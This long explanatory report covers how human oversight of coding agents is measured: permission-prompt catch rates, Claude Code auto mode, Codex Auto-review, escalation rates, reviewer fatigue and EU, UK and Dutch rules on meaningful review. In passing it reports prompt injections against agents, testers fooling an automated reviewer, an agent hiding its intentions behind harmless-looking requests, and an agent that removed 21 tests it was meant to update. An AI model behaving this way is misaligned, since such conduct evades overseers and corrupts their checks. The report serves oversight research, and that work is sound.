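Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 1,053 responses come from different people. The 95% interval for the catch rate is narrow, from 11.6% to 15.8%. But one response per person is too few to tell which testers were good reviewers. Anthropic doesn't break down the catch rate by type of command, and testers may have been much better at noticing a command that deletes a folder than one that sends a password to an outside website.

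Anthropic published the experiment to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. The company has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. Its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But Willison noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

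Each of these objections casts doubt on the exact figure, but to match the classifier, developers at work would have to catch more than six times the share that the testers caught.

People have done far better than the testers in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and about 6% of the necessary ones. They had a much easier job than a developer who sees one dangerous command after dozens of routine ones, because they had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal.

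Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment because a developer who checks three such changes a day reviews far fewer prompts than a tester who has already seen fifty.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

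Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity which the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions it flagged in either mode.

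The two groups of users were not comparable either. Auto mode became generally available only on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), so the auto-mode sessions came from people using a preview. They may have been more experienced, or may have kept the new mode away from their riskiest projects. The model that graded the sessions could also have made mistakes, although these would explain the gap only if they differed between the two modes. The comparison is weaker evidence about cause than the experiment, but unlike in the experiment, the users were doing their own work and the damage was real.

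### Why developers approve without looking

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

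The interviewees explained that there were too many requests to read, and that after a while they all looked alike. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to work faster. Another said that with three hours left to deliver the work, they read nothing and just tested the result afterwards.

Sometimes reading the request carefully would not have helped. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses as well as confirmed harm. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the user can't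 tell from the prompt which files that code will change, however long they study it.

These reports can't show how often approvals go wrong, because nobody files a report about an approval that went well. They do show that inattention is only one cause of bad approvals. A longer review would help when a command's danger is visible, but when it isn't, the user needs different information.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review permission prompts carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the finished code also can't undo a command that deleted a file or leaked a password, and such a command may leave no trace in the code.

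Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. The researchers suggest that some developers may pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent's output instead and step in when something goes wrong.

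Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, since a familiar, low-risk command may not need closer review. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If software learns from clicks that a tired user made without reading, it will approve similar requests in future based on weak evidence of what the user wants.

### Which requests get a closer look

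Developers say they pay more attention to riskier requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action and found smaller differences between them. The share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes in the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types, including destructive commands, without close review.

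Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and could include differences in which activities each developer trusts agents with. The ratings measure independence, not approvals, but a company comparing approval rates by type of request should still check whether different people are answering each type.

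All of these figures are self-reported. About half of the practitioners in one survey said they read requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. The two groups differ, but the gap is a good reason to prefer behavioural tests to questionnaires.

In Yan's simulation, the 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked some types of unrequested action much more often than others.

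| Unrequested action | Participants who blocked it |
|---|---|
| Calling the airport to confirm a flight | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Reading private messages | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Buying a $25 airport lounge pass | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Posting publicly that the user is travelling | 27 of 34 (79%) |

Many participants may have thought the call was a good idea. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant would have welcomed it. An organisation that seeds errors must also decide what counts as an error, and should seed actions that its reviewers would agree are wrong.

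### Rules written in advance

Some of Yan's participants wrote permission rules before the simulated day began. They chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In another group, a model reviewed each action first and passed some to the participant.

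| | Approve every action | Rules written in advance | Model reviews first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 | 44 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Average total time | 142.1 seconds | 128.8 seconds | 120.0 seconds |

The rules removed 39% of the prompts but saved little time. After statistical adjustment, people with rules took 12.9 seconds less, including the time they spent writing the rules, than those who approved everything. The 95% interval ran from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period because people write the rules only once.

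The rules also gave weaker protection. Participants who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved every action. (Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the participants who had been in the original random assignment.)

The main reason was that people seldom used the rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unrequested actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those 199 prompts (67%). The group that was asked about every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. It is unclear why the rules group was more lenient, and the comparison is inexact because its prompts covered only the categories in which each person had chosen to be asked.

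"Never" would have worked well for private information, because every request involving it in the simulation was for an unrequested action. Participants could not have known that, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". In the group with a reviewing model, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants. Participants approved 46% of these, which limited the benefit of escalation.

Rules can also reduce prompts by covering files instead of commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system in which the user sets permissions for each location, and the agent's changes to files stay provisional until the user accepts them. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user interactions per task with this system and 0.9 without it, and it completed nearly all the tasks either way. An automated script approved every prompt, so the test measured the number of interruptions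 but not how long people would take to respond or how well they would judge the actions.

Claude Code's allow rules remove prompts less selectively. A rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python script that deletes files. Anthropic explains that auto mode therefore ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Users still see a prompt if they have written a rule that requires one, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. These prompts cover actions that are much riskier on average than the routine commands users used to review, so the 3% rejection rate from before the change is not a suitable baseline for them.

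## How often coding agents stop for a person

A user can interrupt a coding agent while it is working, which is an intervention. The agent can also stop and ask the user something, which is an escalation. Permission prompts are escalations too, but fixed rules trigger them, whereas the agent chooses when to ask a question. The interruption rate depends mainly on how closely users watch and how often they dislike what they see. The escalation rate depends on how the developer trained the agent and on what the software lets it do without asking.

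### Less approval and more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. It counts interruptions per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
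| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

The approval figures compare users with fewer than 50 sessions with those with about 750. As users gained experience, they gave up one form of oversight and used another more.

Both changes can have the same cause. Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 12 of every 100 turns, and the user notices 10 of them. A user who reviews each action before it runs might refuse 6 of the bad steps at the prompt and interrupt Claude during the other 4. A user who has turned off the prompts must interrupt all 10 times. The interruption rate rises from 4% to 10%, although both users stop the same number of mistakes. If the second user notices only 8, the interruption rate still doubles, to 8%, even though oversight has become worse.

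Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still monitoring Claude, and suggests that they may also have better instincts for when to step in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day and may have worked differently from the start. The rates are group averages, so they don't show that the people who turned off approval interrupted more.

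Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, those users interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

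Interrupting also requires enough time to react. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder takes far less. In early January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, by which time the user may well have stopped watching. Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. However, a person may be able to stop a quick, irreversible action only before it starts.

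Anthropic staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall more reassuring, because staff who had simply stopped paying attention would have no obvious reason to get better results. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest ones.

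### When the agent asks

On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to Anthropic. Claude asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones. This suggests it can recognise some of its own uncertainty, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as plan mode may also affect how often it asks.

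The reasons for stopping show how many different decisions this rate combines.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Agents asked for approval in only about one in nine stops. When an agent asks for a missing password, the user gets a chance to look at the work, but the agent would have had to stop even if it had no doubts about the task. A company interested in oversight should therefore count requests for approval separately from requests for information.

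An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer questions. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted Claude more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

The definition of a question may explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues illustrate these stops with Claude Code's question tool, which presents the user with options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. The samples also differ. The 16.4% covers only the most complex goals, while the 3% covers all kinds of work. The SWE-chat developers were early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% of sessions came from the tool's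 own code repository. The dataset does not include logs of work that a developer abandoned entirely.

The intervention rate in the same data depends even more on definition. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. If these later corrections count as interventions, the rate is about 50%. An AI model labelled them and agreed with human labels in 79% of a test sample, so the 45.7% is approximate. Even so, a dashboard that counts only presses of the stop key would miss most interventions.

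Some recorded interruptions may be responses to an escalation by the agent. The agent's last action was presenting a finished plan in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all agent tool calls. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. But Claude Code asks for approval at this point, so some of these users may have been declining a plan when asked.

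How often agents ask questions also depends on the type of work. They asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, restructured or connected to another system, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. As at the benefits office, a change in the mix of work can therefore change the overall rate even if the rate for each type stays the same.

### Ten thousand actions in Codex

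Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit certain files and run commands freely. By default, it must ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second AI agent answers these requests instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use.

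Of these actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denials among reviewed requests | 7 / 720 | 1.0% |
| Denials among all actions | 7 / 10,000 | 0.07% |
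| Escalation to a person with manual approval | 720 / 10,000 | 7.2% |
| Escalation to a person with Auto-review | 3 / 10,000 | 0.03% |

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer's approval rate was 99.1% of requests, or 99.93% of all actions, which means it denied 0.9% or 0.07%. The all-actions figure includes actions that never went to the reviewer, so it mostly reflects how many actions the sandbox allowed without review. Even if the reviewer had denied half of the 720 requests, 96.4% of all actions would still have gone ahead.

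Escalation to a person fell by a factor of 240 in this example, and OpenAI gives the general figure as roughly 200. The agent asked to leave the sandbox as often as before, but who answered its requests changed. An organisation that records only the requests reaching its staff would see a sharp drop in escalation and could wrongly conclude that the agent was asking less often.

Other systems filter escalations less drastically. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of AI agents translated six programs from C to Rust. The agents raised 125 escalations. An automated delegate resolved 96 and passed the other 29 to the user, whose responses, called "interventions" in the paper, took about five minutes each. In ten cases the user had to clarify the task. In six, an agent had gone off track and automated attempts to correct it had failed;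 one agent had removed 21 tests it was supposed to update.

After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, it may continue only in a materially safer way and must otherwise ask the user. Codex also ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The software records this as an interrupt, so an analyst has to separate these stops from stops by users. Timeouts should also be counted separately from denials, because a reviewer that ran out of time has not judged the action unsafe.

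Users can reverse a denial by selecting it from a list and approving it for one retry, which the reviewer checks again. The share of denials that users reverse is an override rate for the automated reviewer, and a high rate would suggest that the reviewer is too strict. The rate can't show wrong approvals, because users aren't asked about the 713 approved actions.

### How OpenAI tested the automated reviewer

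Trębacz and colleagues used real requests to test the reviewer for usability and mostly artificial ones to test it for safety, because real traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

| Test cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from March 2026 that users had approved | Reviewer approved 99.1% |
| Artificial cases in which the agent did more than the user wanted | Reviewer denied 90.3% |
| Artificial prompt injections that run malicious code or send data out | Reviewer denied 99.3% |
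| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | Reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1% |

For prompt injections of all types, including those that delete or tamper with data, the figure drops from 99.3% to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer let the rest through mostly because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. The benchmark result is generous because a run counts as a success if the reviewer denies any action, even one other than the harmful action.

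The first row gives a rough false override rate. If the users were right to approve those requests, the reviewer wrongly denied 0.9% of them. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests, about as many as in OpenAI's illustration, so the seven denials there are no evidence that the reviewer stopped anything dangerous. The artificial cases provide that evidence, as seeded errors did in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

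OpenAI does not present the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company was still fixing these weaknesses. The reviewer sees the conversation and the requested action but not the agent's private reasoning, and it examines only requests to leave the sandbox. An agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need to make a request. Trębacz and colleagues say these risks need other kinds of monitoring.

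### A reviewer who tires

If people answer requests less carefully as the number grows, sending them fewer could make a system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this effect. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

where l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C reviews, the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With C = 25, reliability after 45 reviews is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.6, and it reaches the floor after 65.

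Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or misleading. The simulation treats 83 of the 125 as dangerous because Turan had labelled them as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a chosen cutoff went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the cutoff reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

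| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a review capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones.

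Suppose the reviewer has C = 25 and will handle well over 65 requests. Under the formula, one extra harmless request at the start moves every later review one place along, which lowers reliability by two percentage points in each of the 40 reviews where it is declining. If all 40 concerned dangerous actions, the reviewer would miss 0.8 more of them on average. If about two thirds did, as in Turan's set, the reviewer would miss about 0.5 more.

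The safest rate required 80 reviews, 64% of the 125 actions, which was far above the reviewer's capacity. By the end, the reviewer was stopping only one dangerous action in five, but actions that ran automatically could not be stopped at all. The scores were also poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones, so sending the reviewer fewer requests would have let more dangerous actions run without review.

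Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The simulation shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way, and Turan proposes a study with human reviewers to test whether they do. The assumption that a fresh reviewer never misses anything looks optimistic, since Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. In another respect, the model may be too harsh, because its formula has no term for rest, so a reviewer never recovers after a break.

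Two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary coding, so the 64% rate is not a target for real software. When danger is rare, most requests take up a person's attention with harmless actions, and a guard that ranks risks reasonably well would probably do best by asking much less often. The danger labels are also debatable, since three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on them (kappa of 0.52).

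In OpenAI's figures, 7.2% of actions produce a request under manual approval. Applying the formula to these figures, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach the floor after about 900 actions with manual approval and after more than 200,000 with Auto-review. This is the best argument for filtering requests, although the benefit depends on the automated reviewer catching the dangerous ones or passing them on.

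### What a rising or falling escalation rate can mean

Escalation can fall for several reasons, each of which leaves different evidence. The agent may need less help, which is good, or it may have started to guess, which is bad. Someone may also have changed a setting, in which case the fall may not reflect any change in the agent.

| Why fewer cases reach a person | What the records should show |
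|---|---|
| The agent needs less help | Fewer questions on the same type of task, with no increase in later corrections |
| The agent guesses instead of asking | Fewer questions, followed by more corrections and undone work |
| An administrator or user widened the permissions | More actions that run under a rule, and a change in the settings file |
| An automated reviewer answers the requests | As many requests from the agent, but fewer sent to people |
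| The work has changed | Steady rates for each type of task, but different proportions of each |

Wider permissions can greatly reduce how often an agent requests approval. If a new rule allowed 600 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example, requests would fall from 7.2% to 1.2% of the agent's actions before any reviewer saw them. OpenAI recommends widening the boundary for common, safe work through narrow rules, such as one that permits a particular test command, rather than broad rules that cover every Python command.

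Coding agents can already record most of what an analyst needs to tell these cases apart. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can log whether each permission request was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision. Sources include a configuration setting, an automatic script, a user's one-time approval and a user's permanent approval. If the source of accepted actions shifts from "user" to "configuration" in these logs, the fall in prompts comes from the configured rules. Codex can export users' requests, approval decisions, the results of actions and blocked network connections, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of its own security controls.

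According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code records the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from the time spent running the action. The first measurement includes both the delay before a person starts reviewing and the review itself, so a long wait could mean that the person was reading carefully or was away.

An increase in escalation is just as ambiguous. The agent may face harder tasks, a new model may be more cautious, or an administrator may have restricted the sandbox. About 12% of Claude's stops were requests for missing credentials or access, so one expired company password could also produce a burst of questions without any change in the agent's judgment. Recording the reason for each stop would quickly reveal such a fault.

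Logs are least useful for distinguishing an agent that needs less help from one that guesses. Later corrections provide some evidence, but only if users notice the errors. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users usually find errors only by inspecting the output.

A more direct test would give the agent some tasks that lack an essential detail and others that are complete. The share of incomplete tasks on which it asks corresponds to a catch rate, and the share of complete tasks on which it asks corresponds to a false override rate. Both are necessary because an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, as Anthropic points out in its discussion of trustworthy agents. Suppose a new version of an agent asks half as many questions. If it still asks about 90% of the missing details, it has mostly dropped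 needless questions. If it now asks about only 40%, it is interrupting users less because it is making choices they would have wanted to make themselves.

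## What a review of under 30 seconds indicates

Organisations that log review duration often flag reviews that fall below a set time, such as 30 seconds for a complex decision. A review that short can show that the reviewer did not read a long file in full, but not whether the decision was wrong.

### Where the warning values come from

A practitioner guide to the EU AI Act gives two different thresholds for when a review is too short. On one page, it says that people who consistently take under 5 seconds over decisions requiring substantive analysis are unlikely to be providing oversight. On another, it says the same of people who consistently take under 60 seconds. A reviewer who usually takes 20 seconds is above the first threshold but below the second. The guide advises adjusting the 60 seconds to the complexity of the case, but it cites no study for either figure.

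The consultant Nakrani gives another value, writing that "Eight seconds is not review", based on an anecdote. The 30-second figure also appears to be a rule of thumb. No study seems to have shown that people's checks of AI decisions become unreliable below 30 seconds, and one value is unlikely to suit every task. Doctors typically close hospital drug alerts within 2 to 8 seconds, so a 30-second threshold would flag most of them, including many that doctors were right to dismiss.

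The guide also has warning values for override rates. Below 2–5%, it suspects automation bias, and above 20–30%, it suspects a poor system or reviewers who disagree with the system's logic. The formula for the override rate, e × h + (1 − e) × f, shows how badly these values can misfire. (As before, e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the catch rate and f the false override rate.)

| e | h | f | Override rate | Warning |
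|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1.0% | Too low |
| 30% | 20% | 1% | 6.7% | None |
| 30% | 90% | 1% | 27.7% | Possibly too high |

The only reviewers who escape a warning are the ones who miss four fifths of the errors.

Some warnings also occur by chance. If the true override rate is 5% and an office reviews 100 cases a month, it will see two or fewer overrides in about one month out of eight.

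The guide's better suggestion is to set an expected range for the override rate based on the system's documented accuracy and the type of decision. If tests show that a system is wrong 10% of the time, and the organisation wants reviewers to catch at least 80% of errors and reject no more than 2% of correct outputs, the override rate should be around 10%. A rate of 3% would then deserve investigation, but it would be about right for a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

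### What EU law requires

The AI Act sets no minimum review time and no target override rate. Its oversight rules are in Article 14, which concerns the design of high-risk systems, and Article 26, which concerns the organisations that use them.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before the organisation acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum work can be exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

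Article 14 is mostly about what reviewers are able to do, so ten-second approvals don't by themselves show that the system's design breaches it. Article 26 is more relevant when reviewers are rushed. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who gives staff 500 complex files a day would struggle to argue that they have the necessary support, but the article doesn't set a minimum review time.

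Organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Six months may be too short to check reviews against later appeals. The logs also don't have to record when a reviewer opened a document, so an organisation that wants to measure review duration may have to record this itself.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

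| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

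Those standards could make the oversight duty more specific. Drafts of three, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were available by May 2026, but most were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The Omnibus also calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, among others. The standards or the guidelines could include a numerical threshold, but a single threshold for all high-risk systems would have the same faults as the 30-second rule.

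The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why it is hard to set numerical thresholds for human oversight. Traditional compliance tests don't easily cover a requirement that people stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on a system. A checklist can confirm that reviewers attended a course on automation bias, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they still defer to wrong outputs.

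### The SCHUFA judgment and the General Data Protection Regulation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it matters whether a human reviewer contributed anything.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

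The judgment sets no threshold, in percentages or seconds, for when a lender draws too strongly on a score. A lender that follows the score 97% of the time might be drawing strongly on it, or might have reached nearly the same decisions independently. Review times could help distinguish these cases, because loan officers who decide within five seconds of seeing a score have had little opportunity to consider anything else.

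The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion in its 2025 paper, which it says is not a legal interpretation. It wants organisations to presume that a process is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to arrange effective oversight accordingly. It tells them to allow appropriate and sufficient time, depending on the decision, but gives no general minimum.

Productivity targets can also cause short reviews. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data with welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. A log would have shown short reviews, but retraining individual employees would not have changed the targets that caused them.

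### UK and Dutch guidance

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has been more permissive about solely automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a system that allows such decisions with safeguards. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

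The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists the conditions that human involvement must meet to count as more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must look at the decision while it can still be changed, have the power to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the relevant data behind the decision. None of these conditions sets a minimum time, but a short review can be evidence that the last one wasn't met. A reviewer who had four pages of relevant data open for ten seconds can't have considered most of it.

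The draft calls for this assessment every time, so an average isn't enough to demonstrate compliance. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a four-part framework that requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. A reviewer who only checks that the algorithm read its inputs correctly would not meet this requirement, however long the check took.

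Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming* reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority, when announcing its consultation, warned that time constraints or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. Published summaries of the guidance mention no minimum review time. The authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) includes a comment that court precedents on the subject are scarce, so organisations can't take a figure from case law either. In the Cigna case, an American judge treated an average review time of 1.2 seconds as relevant to who had made the decision, but 1.2 seconds would fall below any plausible threshold.

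### Deriving a floor from reading speed

For each type of decision, an organisation can calculate a minimum time, below which a proper review is implausible. The simplest method starts with how much text the reviewer has to read. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), a meta-analysis of reading studies, puts the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. The average reader therefore reads 119 words in 30 seconds, about a short paragraph.

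The floor for a decision type is then:

floor in seconds = 60 × words that the reviewer must read / reading speed + time to check the evidence

The office should use a fast reading speed to set the minimum review time. A speed of 300 words a minute is safer than 238, which would flag quick readers who read everything. For planning staff numbers, the office should use an average or slow speed and add time for thinking, since a team that spends only the minimum time on each review has no margin for a difficult case.

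The word count should cover only what this decision requires. A benefits file might run to 5,000 words, of which the caseworker needs the system's reasons, the claimant's statement and two payslips. For the invented benefits office, the floors might look like this:

| Decision type | Words to read | Reading time at 300 words a minute | Time to check evidence | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address check | 40 | 8 seconds | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
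| Change of amount | 150 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Refusal | 600 | 120 seconds | 90 seconds | 210 seconds |

A uniform 30-second rule would flag an address check that was adequately reviewed in 20 seconds but pass a refusal that was reviewed in 40. The caseworker who spent six and a half minutes on the payroll conflict was well over the minimum review time for refusals.

Reading speed is a poor guide when the evidence isn't prose. An experienced radiologist can take in much of an image at a glance, and a table of bank transactions may take far longer to read than its word count suggests. Reading speed can also rule out a full reading, as when a reviewer spends forty seconds on a 600-word file, but it can't confirm that anyone read the file, even if the review lasted four minutes.

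### Timing careful reviews

For decisions that involve more than reading, the office can time people who are reviewing carefully. Similarly, the practitioner guide recommends that experts assess the minimum time a typical case needs and that the organisation reconsider the figure every year.

Suppose the office asks experienced caseworkers to review 40 refusals with no daily target, and uses the second-shortest review time as the floor. About 5% of careful reviews should fall below it. If caseworkers then review 2,000 refusals in a month, the office should expect about 100 reviews below the floor even if everyone is careful. Short reviews are therefore a warning sign only if there are more than about 100 that month.

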